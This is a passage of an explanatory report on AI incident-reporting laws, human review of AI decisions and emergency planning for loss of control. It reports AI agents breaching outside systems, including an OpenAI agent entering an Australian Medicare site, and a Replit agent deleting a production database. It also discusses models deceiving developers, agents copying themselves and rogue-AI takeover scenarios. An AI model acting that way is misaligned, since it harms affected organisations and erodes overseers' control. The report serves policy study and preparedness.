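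| EU AI Act, most capable models | "Serious incidents" | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

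These laws set a high threshold. California's critical safety incidents are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that significantly raises such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

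On the known facts, the Medicare breach does not seem to meet the Californian definition, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was imminent. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits this breach better. But the Act regulates models on the European market, so it may well not cover an unreleased model that enters an Australian website.

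If each deadline had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the breach, notice would have come 26 days earlier under New York's 72-hour deadline, 24 days earlier under the European five-day deadline, and 14 days earlier under California's 15-day deadline. Whether any deadline applied would therefore have affected the timing more than which one applied. None of them would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

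Even a timely report might not have reached the organisation whose computers the agent had entered, because these laws send reports to regulators and don't clearly require developers to warn victims. Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyberattacks within 12 hours, but an operator can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Only the developer is sure to have a record of what its agent did, so the developer should be required to warn the victim directly.

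Australia may go further. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. One is to "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines, including for agents that cause cyber incidents, so no new duty exists yet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, with legislation expected in 2027.

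If a broad duty required developers to report every failed login by every agent, officials could soon have a backlog, as open-source maintainers do with AI-written bug reports. A two-stage rule would avoid much of this backlog. Developers would warn an affected organisation within a day or two, and send regulators a full report only if the incident caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

### Incident databases and first filings

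The public can learn very little from the first official filings because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any, or whether the reports led to any repairs.

Public incident databases rely mostly on the press. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) is one of five reports behind the AI Incident Database's entry on the Replit deletion. The database includes that case because Lemkin has a large following and posted about it as it happened. A company that loses a database and quietly restores it has good reason to keep silent. A search of news reports could not have found the Medicare breach until September 2026.

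Developers' own disclosures fill part of the gap. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. That clustering may reflect which records OpenAI reviewed more than when its agents behaved worst. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised systems at three or more organisations, which it did not name.

Outsiders can sometimes detect agents' activity. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, said that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian health institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Independent detection is valuable because it doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to look.

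None of these sources shows how common accidents are, because none records how many tasks agents complete safely. Twenty accidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might be acceptable in a billion. The sources also miss most near misses, from which people could learn the same lessons with much less harm. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake through it get some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI agents could record cases such as an agent trying to delete a database but lacking permission.

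### When institutions hand over decisions

Accidents caused by AI agents have so far been limited and mostly reversible, but the gradual handover of decisions to AI that Bernardi and colleagues describe could be harder to notice and undo. As the work becomes harder for people to follow, institutions may also use AI to check it. Each step may be sensible, and there may be no single incident to report.

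Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at all three stages. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes decisions until a system has passed trials, as new medicines must (avoidance). They could also require human review, audits and whistleblower protection (defence). Agencies could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, much as competition authorities break up a company's harmful arrangements (remedy).

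Human review is the most popular of these, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, even though they had the training to spot the errors. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%.

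Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When the person alone was more accurate than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. Human review may therefore become less useful as AI improves.

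Reviewing an AI system's decisions can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer corrects six of the errors but also overrules 2% of the 990 correct decisions, or about 20. The number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to about 24. The review could still be worthwhile if the six errors would have been disastrous and the 20 new ones were minor. Review should therefore focus on decisions where one mistake would be very harmful, rather than cover everything equally.

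Better review procedures may help. A doctor can record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it. An organisation can also insert known errors to test whether reviewers notice them, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to baggage scans. These tests would at least show when reviewers are no longer checking the AI's work properly.

An agency can remove an AI system from its role only if someone else can still do the job, and relying on AI may also weaken the skills needed to do it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began to use AI to find growths. In procedures without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain the fall, but the result suggests that people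 lose skills quickly when they stop practising them.

### Emergency plans for an agent that can't readily be stopped

A different kind of plan is needed for a sudden loss of control, in which an AI system keeps acting against people's wishes and nobody can simply switch it off. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain with great difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, which they could not contain.

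Much of the planning for bounded accidents resembles other emergency planning. Governments need to decide who declares an emergency, who can order a data centre to disconnect, and how to reach developers, cloud companies and foreign governments at any hour. Officials need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected network, and hospitals and power companies must be able to run without that network for a while. Investigators need preserved records, and someone has to decide when it is safe to reconnect.

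A warning can easily miss the right people. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email went unread for 35 hours, even though Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock. A delay like that could be disastrous if an agent were still active and spreading to other systems.

Officials would also have to act before they were sure that an emergency was real. Suppose disconnecting a data centre costs £20 million, an uncontained system would cause £10 billion of damage, and disconnection would prevent that damage half the time. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 0.4%. At that threshold, nearly all shutdowns would be false alarms. A company that had to bear the whole cost of each shutdown would be tempted to wait, so governments should settle in advance who pays.

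The options are much worse once a system is running in many places. Vermeer (2025), in a paper for RAND, examined three last-resort measures against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI systems to hunt it. He found that none was likely to work reliably and that all could do great damage.

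Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI far more capable than people would defeat any attempt to contain it, and that humanity would be unable to learn from the failure and try again. If they are right, backups and emergency telephone lines would be almost no help, and the only useful measures would be those that prevent anyone from building such an AI. Toner also excludes AI takeover from her case for adaptation, though she is less certain of the outcome.

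Preparing is still worthwhile because not every loss of control would involve such a system. An agent might copy itself to a few hundred computers without being able to outwit the people looking for it. A fast response could then save a hospital network or a city's electricity supply. Nobody will know at the start of an emergency which kind it is. Most of the preparations would also help in an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth paying for even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the worst case.

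That argument supports spending money on emergency plans, but not building a more dangerous system because a plan exists. Governments can practise disconnecting a data centre and running a hospital with paper records, but no one can test in advance whether a plan would work against a system more capable than everyone taking part in the exercise.
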